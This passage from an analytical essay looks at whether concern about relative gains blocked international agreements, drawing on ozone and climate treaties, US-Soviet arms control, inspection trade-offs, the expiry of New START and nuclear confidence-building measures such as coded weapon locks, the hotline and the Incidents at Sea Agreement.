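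It is less certain how much of this the treaty caused. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. They would expect this pattern from countries acting without regard to each other, so they suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

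That finding is strongest for the first few years and for rich countries. We can infer little from it about India and China, which joined only after others had agreed to pay. The later tightening of the limits also mattered a great deal. Dutch and American researchers whose work the OECD describes estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no controls and double under the original 1987 limits. They estimated that under the stricter 1992 limits, rates would peak at about 10 per cent above normal around 2060.

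### What the United States expected from each treaty

Sunstein argues that the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of its own expected gains and costs under each. The Montreal figures below come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 1980s. He compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

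| US costs and benefits, in billions of dollars | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefits if only the United States acts | 1,373 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result if all parties comply | +3,554 | −313 |

The United States would have gained from the Montreal cuts even if no other country had made them, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. It could act without waiting for enough others to join. It still had reason to want them in, because growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would eventually have outweighed its own cuts. The EPA expected half the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 with no controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

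Kyoto offered far smaller benefits. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, because it did not limit developing countries' emissions and required only small cuts from industrial countries. Their estimates of the American cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission rights. Even the lowest estimate was more than seven times the benefit.

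These figures deserve some suspicion. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gave a lot of weight to lives far in the future. The Clinton administration at one point estimated that Kyoto would cost an average family only $70 to $110 a year in energy bills. When Sunstein's article appeared again in 2008, Daniel Magraw replied that it played down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

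Another difficulty is that Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000, three years after the Senate had made its opposition clear, so senators can't have been responding to them. Sunstein accepts that most politicians had only a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little. That would have been enough, because the treaties differ so much. No plausible correction to the estimates would make Montreal a bad bargain for the United States, and only a large one would make Kyoto a good bargain.

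### The Senate's objection to Kyoto

In 1995, governments agreed in Berlin that industrial countries should limit their emissions first. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel that rejected this approach. The Byrd-Hagel resolution urged the president not to sign any agreement that limited American emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. Byrd explained serious harm as "capital flight and a loss of jobs in the United States" (quoted in Barrett 1998, *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*).

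The Kyoto Protocol failed the first condition. It required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–12, the European Union 8 per cent and Japan 6 per cent. It set no limits for China and India. Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level, although its economic collapse had already taken its emissions well below that, and it could sell the difference to other countries. President Clinton signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President Bush rejected it in a letter that named China and India among the exempt countries.

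On its face, this is a relative-gains objection, since senators from both parties refused to accept limits that a rising competitor would escape. Orgland (2020), a master's dissertation, argues more generally that the cost of cutting emissions triggers fears about relative gains, and that most climate treaties don't address those fears. States are more likely to have such fears about energy than about CFCs, because cheap power supports a country's whole economy, including weapons production.

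But a Senate that cared only about American costs would have made the same demand. If developing countries had accepted limits, American firms could have bought cheaper emission rights from them. In that case, Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate falls from $325 billion to $91 billion. Fewer factories would have had a reason to move abroad, and the treaty would have done more to slow warming. Byrd's examples of harm, capital flight and lost jobs, are absolute losses. We therefore can't infer from the demand for equal treatment which concern motivated the Senate.

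Sunstein's figures put V in Grieco's formula, the American gain from Kyoto, at −$313 billion. On these figures, even a government with a k of zero, which would not care how well China did, would refuse. Fear of China's gain may still have made the refusal firmer and more popular.

Hard bargaining is a weaker explanation for the Senate's opposition. Byrd told the Senate that his resolution would "add strength to our US negotiating team", and the Clinton administration tried at Kyoto to get developing countries to accept future limits. However, a government that is only holding out for better terms should settle when it sees the final offer, but Barrett reports that some senators asked for the finished treaty so that they could vote it down.

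The Senate's vote on ozone is a better test, because the United States stood to gain from the treaty. In March 1988 senators unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten more years to comply. The unequal obligations clearly did not bother them enough to reject a treaty worth so much to the country. This was not a hard test, however, because China was a much weaker competitor then than it is now.

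The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol is a harder case. The parties adopted it in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Developing countries, including China, again received later deadlines. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, when relations with China were far worse than in 1997. Senators had noticed the inequality, since they first attached a demand that the treaty stop treating China as a developing country, but they did not make ratification conditional on China's agreement.

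Kigali is also, in effect, a climate agreement. By September 2025 it had 164 parties, and the WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. The Institute of Directors article credits its design, which includes a trade measure like the one in the original treaty. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett (2009) concludes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that the Montreal Protocol had done more to limit greenhouse gases than Kyoto had.

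Kyoto had no trade restrictions. Barrett warned in 1998 that it did little to deter countries from staying out and nothing to deter members from breaking their promises, and that countries that foresaw this would have less reason to invest in cuts. Canada, whose emissions rose far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Copying Montreal's restrictions would have been difficult, because almost everything a country exports takes energy to make. Barrett cautions in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that strong trade restrictions on behalf of a climate treaty might lack credibility. A ban also hurts the countries that impose it, most of all when there are many outsiders. In the ten-country example, three members that shut out the other seven would each lose 7.

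### Letting states set their own targets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the division over who must accept limits by letting each state choose its own. Every party must submit a target and adopt measures to pursue it, but has no legal duty to reach it. China and India could therefore join on the same legal terms as the United States without accepting limits set by others. President Obama could also bring the United States in without asking the Senate to approve an unequal bargain.

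States made unambitious pledges under the Paris Agreement because a state has little reason to promise more than it would have done alone if others' pledges don't depend on its own. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021), Barrett used a game to examine this problem and found that Paris, like earlier climate agreements, fails to assure states that others will act too. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century even if states fulfilled all their pledges, whereas the agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C.

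The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, even though the agreement lets each country set its own targets. It rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. In January 2026, Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were both adopted.

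When Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, he said the agreement was less about the climate than about other countries gaining a financial advantage over the United States. This complaint about relative gains fits the agreement poorly, because the United States had set its own target and could have lowered it at any time without leaving. If an unequal burden had been the whole problem, a weaker target would have solved it. The episode suggests that a government can use the language of relative gains to reject an agreement it opposes for other reasons, such as a wish to expand oil and coal production.

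### Commercial advantage in the ozone talks

Competition between firms affected the ozone negotiations from the start. After the United States banned most CFC sprays, Europe overtook it as the main source of CFC emissions. In 1983 Washington began to press other countries for a similar ban, which would have cost American firms almost nothing extra but European firms a lot. Britain resisted especially hard because CFC exports earned it a lot of foreign currency and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, had great influence on its government.

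DuPont's change of position in 1986 made the Europeans more suspicious. Sunstein reports that the European Community suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes, and thought this was why the Reagan administration wanted strict controls. He thinks American firms probably did see an advantage over foreign rivals in the new products, but adds that DuPont also cared about its public image and made little money from CFCs. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty, because production might otherwise move to those that stayed out.

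The same rivalry affected the treaty's rules. Negotiators argued over whether to limit each country's production or its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A limit on production alone could have protected the established exporters, many of them European, by keeping new competitors from expanding. A limit on consumption alone would have left producers free to make more for sale abroad. The parties limited both, and the OECD explains that they did so to avoid giving any one region a disproportionate commercial advantage.

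Developing countries had similar worries. The ten-year delay allowed them to keep using old chemicals but risked leaving them with old industries while their competitors adopted newer technology. In 1997 a group of African countries asked for export controls on used refrigerators and other products that relied on CFCs, fearing that cheap imports would tie them to obsolete technology and cost them more later. The other parties accepted only a recommendation.

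States compared their gains closely in the ozone negotiations, and European resistance helped to delay an agreement for several years. The claim that environmental cooperation is free of relative-gains concerns is therefore wrong as a general statement, but it is much closer to the truth if it refers only to the fear Grieco described, that a partner will use its gains against the state. The Europeans worried about sales and jobs, and Britain's position changed along with its industry's prospects. By 1990 ICI saw a market for substitutes, and the European Community, once the main obstacle, wanted a clear timetable for ending CFC production. The prospect of profits for one of its own firms would not have reassured a government that feared American power.

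The money at stake was also too small to change the balance of power. American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, and a European firm that fell behind could catch up by developing its own substitutes, as ICI set out to do.

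## Limits on arms between the United States and the Soviet Union

Nuclear missiles, unlike CFCs, were central to the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries planned for war with each other, and neither had another rival of comparable strength. From 1972 they signed a series of agreements limiting their weapons, including one that openly allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States. Grieco's theory would predict very little cooperation under these conditions.

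### The unequal missile ceilings of 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One restricted missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. (A launcher is a silo on land or a tube in a submarine.)

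| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could increase its submarine launchers, to as many as 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it scrapped an older launcher for each one it added.

The Soviet total was 38 per cent higher, but the agreement did not cover long-range bombers or warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. It had about three times as many bombers. It also had more than twice as many warheads on fewer missiles, because American missiles had begun to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union had not yet deployed anything similar. The freeze hardly constrained the United States, which had no plans to build more launchers in those five years, while the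 Soviet Union was adding to its force.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, thought these advantages would not last. Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered the technique, and the United States would then be behind in both missiles and warheads. The Senate voted 56 to 35 to attach his amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, asking the president to make sure that no later treaty limited American long-range forces to lower levels than Soviet ones.

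The Jackson amendment is clear evidence that senators cared about relative gains. That concern did not stop them from approving the Interim Agreement, but it did change later agreements. In 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal totals. Jackson still opposed SALT II, partly because it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of a type the United States did not have. Arsenals that are equal by one measure can be unequal by another, so a senator looking for a gap could find one. SALT II never reached a vote in the Senate, because President Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

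Two things may explain why the inequality of 1972 did not block agreement. The two sides could offset an advantage in one weapon against an advantage in another, which is a kind of side payment. Powell's account also fits, because each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and 648 extra launchers would not have won the Soviet Union a war. Henry Kissinger, defending the SALT I agreement he had negotiated for Nixon, asked in 1974, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" Jackson's side believed that a lead in numbers could intimidate an opponent in a crisis even if it could not win a war, and the record of 1972 cannot show who was right.

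### Why both sides gave up missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, limited interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

Banning a purely defensive weapon can help prevent an arms race. Suppose each side wants to be sure that 200 of its warheads could reach the other. If one side builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, the other needs 300 warheads to be as safe as before. The first side then has a reason to build more interceptors, and the cycle repeats. Both spend a great deal and neither becomes safer. Defences could also make a surprise attack more tempting, because a system that would fail against 1,000 warheads might stop the few dozen that survived a first strike.

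By this reasoning, the treaty benefited both sides about equally. The Soviet government had needed some persuading. In 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected limits on defences because he saw nothing wrong with a country protecting itself.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the ABM Treaty. Congress disliked paying for missile defence, and in 1969 the American system had survived in the Senate only by the vice president's casting vote. A treaty would give the United States an advantage by stopping the Soviet system in exchange for one that Congress might have cancelled anyway. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the United States would use its technology to win a race in defences. Each government could therefore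 believe that it had gained more than the other, which makes an agreement easier even between states that care a lot about relative gains.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics, and that the search for stability cannot explain their talks. This resembles Snidal's point that two rivals may cooperate to stay ahead of everyone else.

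Neither 1972 agreement provided for inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and took the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

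### Letting inspectors into missile factories

Each side could count the other's silos by satellite but could not keep track of small missiles on trucks, which both were deploying in and around Europe by the early 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

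The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both sides ended with none. A Soviet critic who counted the missiles destroyed could call this a large relative loss, while a Soviet supporter who counted the missiles left could call it equality.

The two states found it harder to agree on inspections than on the number of weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces the argument through memoirs and archives. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused because it expected inspectors to study its other weapons. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to US stealth aircraft and radar plants, and the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

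The negotiators solved the problem by narrowing what inspectors could see. Each side allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was the same as that of the banned SS-20. The Americans developed an X-ray scanner that measured only the second stage, which was enough to identify a banned missile without opening its container. The treaty also let inspectors visit listed sites at short notice and watch missiles being destroyed.

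Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. They had concluded that the army mainly wanted to hide its incompetence, and that exposing it might embarrass generals but would not help the United States win a war.

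In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied this and made its own accusations about American launchers in Europe. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so they could not settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because of China, which had never joined the treaty. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, had told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

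### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspection system. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States could accept this because Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His government thought it had little need for them, since it had a nuclear arsenal to deter an attack.

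The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected to Britain and described it.

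It is far from certain that inspectors would have prevented this, even though they helped to enforce the INF Treaty. Inspectors can count missiles as workers cut them up, but a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. To tell the difference, inspectors would have needed wide access to laboratories, which the United States did not want to grant either. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that American governments gave up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories mainly to protect their own biodefence programme.

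### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is so rare because the access that would prove a state is complying may also show the other side where to attack. This is the transparency-security trade-off. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.

Their model has one state that promises not to build a weapon and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the promise holds if

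[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − c

S is the total gain from the agreement, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the value of the weapon to a cheating state compared with being punished, and c is the cost of trying to build it. In each period, an attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. The left side of the formula is the cheating state's expected loss. The state forfeits the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the other side then sees it, or if a failed attempt is detected.

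Suppose S is 10, c is 1 and λ is 10 per cent. Satellites alone detect 30 per cent of attempts, and inspectors can raise this. But if detection rises above 60 per cent, the inspectors learn so much that their government would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| Value of the weapon to a cheat (G) | Detection needed | Result |
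|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11% | Agreement without inspectors |
| 60 | 44% | Agreement with inspectors |
| 90 | 78% | No agreement |

In the last row, both states would gain from a limit but cannot have one. Better inspection would not help, because any inspection that reassured one state would endanger the other.

Grieco treated cheating and unequal gains as separate problems. In this model, inspection is the remedy for cheating, but it creates an unequal gain by giving the inspecting state military knowledge. The inspected state cannot take that knowledge back, and the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use it. This comes close to meeting Fearon's conditions for a real relative-gains problem, although each state in the model cares only about its own gains.

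The evidence comes from three settings that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft and only inspectors could have tracked this. Britain refused inspectors because its stocks of war material had run low. The First Lord of the Admiralty wanted to hide this "bareness of the cupboard", and Britain feared that France would stop trusting its promise of protection if it found out.

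In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had stopped his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. They needed to search his palaces and interview staff of the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected him from assassination, and he feared that the inspections would put him in danger. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

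In 1964, a proposal similar to SALT I would have frozen missile numbers. It required inspectors, whom neither side really wanted, and it failed. Coe and Vaynman argue that by 1972 satellites had become good enough to replace inspectors. Because satellites could detect silos and submarine launch tubes but not missiles, SALT I limited the silos and tubes.

But by 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, as Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix. American satellites had already been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960. Better satellites probably made SALT I easier to verify, but comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot show that they mattered more than the Soviet Union's catching up.

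The main objection to the theory is that it assumes both sides want to stop competing. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile governments will ever limit the weapons they consider critical to their goals.

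Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement instead of paying for a race. This holds in their model, where the stronger side can compensate the weaker one, but it is less convincing in practice because no Soviet government was likely to sign a treaty that made it permanently inferior, whatever it received in return. They also argue that domestic opponents of arms control often asked for inspections that the other side could not safely accept. This explains some American opposition, but not Jackson's, since he objected to the numerical limits. The trade-off is best understood as an obstacle that can by itself prevent an agreement, though removing it does not guarantee one.

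States can sometimes reduce the trade-off. Better sensors let them learn more from a distance, and open societies have fewer secrets for an inspector to find. A neutral inspector could report whether a state was complying and nothing else, but both sides would have to trust the inspector. Iraq, for example, had good reason to distrust inspectors.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe took the argument further in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so they asked which kinds of overlap hinder arms control. They rated 24 technologies on two qualities. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to catch a violation when the two uses look alike, and the same access reveals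 more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits possible with little or no intrusive inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, which covers technologies that both militaries and civilians use widely and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. American and Soviet attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons fell into this zone and failed, because many ordinary spacecraft can also disable a satellite. Frontier AI seems to belong there too, since one model can serve both a hospital and an army.

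The main objection is that the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement. They already knew which technologies states had managed to limit, which may have influenced how they rated difficult cases. They also deliberately leave politics aside and claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. Ratings can also change. The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart until American engineers built a scanner to distinguish them. The dead zone is therefore a good guide to where negotiators will struggle, but they may still succeed.

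### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

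No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may have. Older treaties still ban testing them in the atmosphere or putting them in orbit, and hotlines and agreements on nuclear accidents reduce risk without limiting forces. According to estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), each country has about 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. The last treaty, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Most of the difference between that limit and the estimates arises because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

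China's growing arsenal explains the end of New START better than the transparency-security trade-off does, since both sides had lived with the treaty's inspections for nearly a decade. China had over 600 warheads in 2026 and may have about 1,000 by 2030. If the United States and Russia each stayed at 1,550 while China deployed 1,000, the United States would face 2,550 warheads with 1,550 of its own. Outsiders make agreement easier in Snidal's formula, but they make it harder if the agreement limits the partners while an outsider catches up.

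President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Trump ignored the offer and asked for a treaty that included China, which refused to join. China could have done little to catch up in a single year, so Trump may have been holding out for better terms. But Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States at all. If he meant it, the government did not believe it was giving up an absolute gain.

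On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and did not mention talks on reducing weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Trump did not rule out mutual inspections as part of a future agreement. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

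## Preventing accidents between nuclear rivals

New START has expired, but the United States and Russia still have a direct line between their leaders, a 1971 agreement to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and rules to keep their warships from colliding. These confidence-building measures reduce misunderstanding without limiting the weapons either side can have. They avoid many of the difficulties of arms limits because neither side has to agree on who may have more missiles or let inspectors into its factories. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several of them while preparing for war with each other. The United States and China have signed similar agreements, but these have worked much less well.

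### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the circuit that arms the weapon until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer can't use the weapon without it. The first models took a short numerical code, and later ones also disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) because it had loaded nuclear weapons onto its allies' aircraft in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found some of these planes guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe.

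An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed as many Americans as an authorised one, so Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American safeguards in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn about them. He explained what the locks did, but not how to build one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats these locks, known as permissive action links, as a case in which the United States made its main rival safer to make itself safer.

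China showed interest in the locks in the 1990s, when American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun to exchange visits. The US government declined to help, largely because officials feared that explaining the locks would reveal how American warheads worked. Most of the knowledge would also have gone from the United States to China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was "eager to learn", while the United States led in all three.

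In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the Soviet and Chinese cases, along with American dealings with Pakistan and with Russia after the Cold War. He concludes that what a state can safely share depends on how complex the technology is. A speech can convey the idea of a simple coded lock, and a country that hears it can design its own. Advanced locks are part of the weapon's inner workings, and fitting them takes know-how that engineers pass on mainly by working together, which is hard to do without exposing the weapon's design. Scientists who already know and trust each other are better able to find ways to help without revealing secrets.

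RAND also concludes that earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. With so few cases, it is hard to be sure such contact was decisive. In the late 1990s a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the accusation would probably have ruled out sharing the locks with China however well the scientists knew each other.

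The two countries later cooperated on a less sensitive problem, protecting nuclear material from theft, and opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official contacts. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

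During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no quick and private way to reach each other. Both governments had already proposed better communications, but the Soviet Union had offered them only as part of a plan for general disarmament. In December the United States suggested adopting measures against accidental war one at a time. The two sides agreed on a hotline the following June.

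The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) set up a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver any message promptly to its leader, but neither had to reply.

The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided giving away secrets by encoding their messages with a commercial Norwegian machine instead of their own military equipment. Each side supplied the code tapes for the messages it sent. The United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the part from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the cost of the stretch in between equally.

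In 1967 the United States used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli war to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, so that the Soviets would not misread them. The two governments used the hotline again in the 1973 war and modernised it three times. Nobody can prove that it prevented a war, but both governments probably found it useful, since they kept paying to improve it.

The two sides negotiated a second agreement alongside the talks on missile limits and signed it in September 1971, eight months before SALT I. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the text, under which each side must:

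- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and improve them "as it deems necessary";
- warn the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless;
- warn the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or if something interferes with those systems, where this could create a risk of war;
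- announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The agreement has no inspectors and no expiry date. Since each government judges its own safeguards, neither has to show the other how its weapons work. Fear of cheating is also weaker than usual, because a government that launched a missile by mistake would want the other side to know it was a mistake. Convincing the other side would be harder, since an attacker could also claim that its first missile was an accident. The duty to try to destroy the weapon helps a little, because the other side may be able to see whether that happens.

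### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to the aircraft carrier USS Essex several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks on such incidents that spring. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

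Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships must stay clear of each other's formations and of ships launching aircraft. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto another ship's bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also gives three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the Soviets settled for general rules on the promise that the two sides could return to the issue. They had still not resolved it 45 years later.

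The two navies reviewed the agreement at annual meetings, away from the press. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s, told the U.S. Naval Institute that a Soviet admiral had admitted one of his pilots broke the rules and said the pilot would be punished. Public accusations would have made such an admission much harder.

The most precise evidence of a decline is in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, where Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident. In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler (2016), a naval historian who wrote a book-length history of these incidents, also finds a substantial drop in the first decade.

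The figures of 100 and 40 are second-hand and hard to reconcile with another count. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, mentions over 300 reportable incidents involving the US Navy and its Soviet, Russian or Chinese counterparts since 1972. At 40 a year, the Soviet incidents alone would have passed 300 within eight years, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of an incident.

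The agreement may not explain all of the decline either. American involvement in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets closer together, was ending at about the same time. Overall relations were also improving, and when they worsened again, so did behaviour at sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes alleged Soviet violations in April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Zhang, a Chinese historian who studied American records of the negotiations, concludes that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation.

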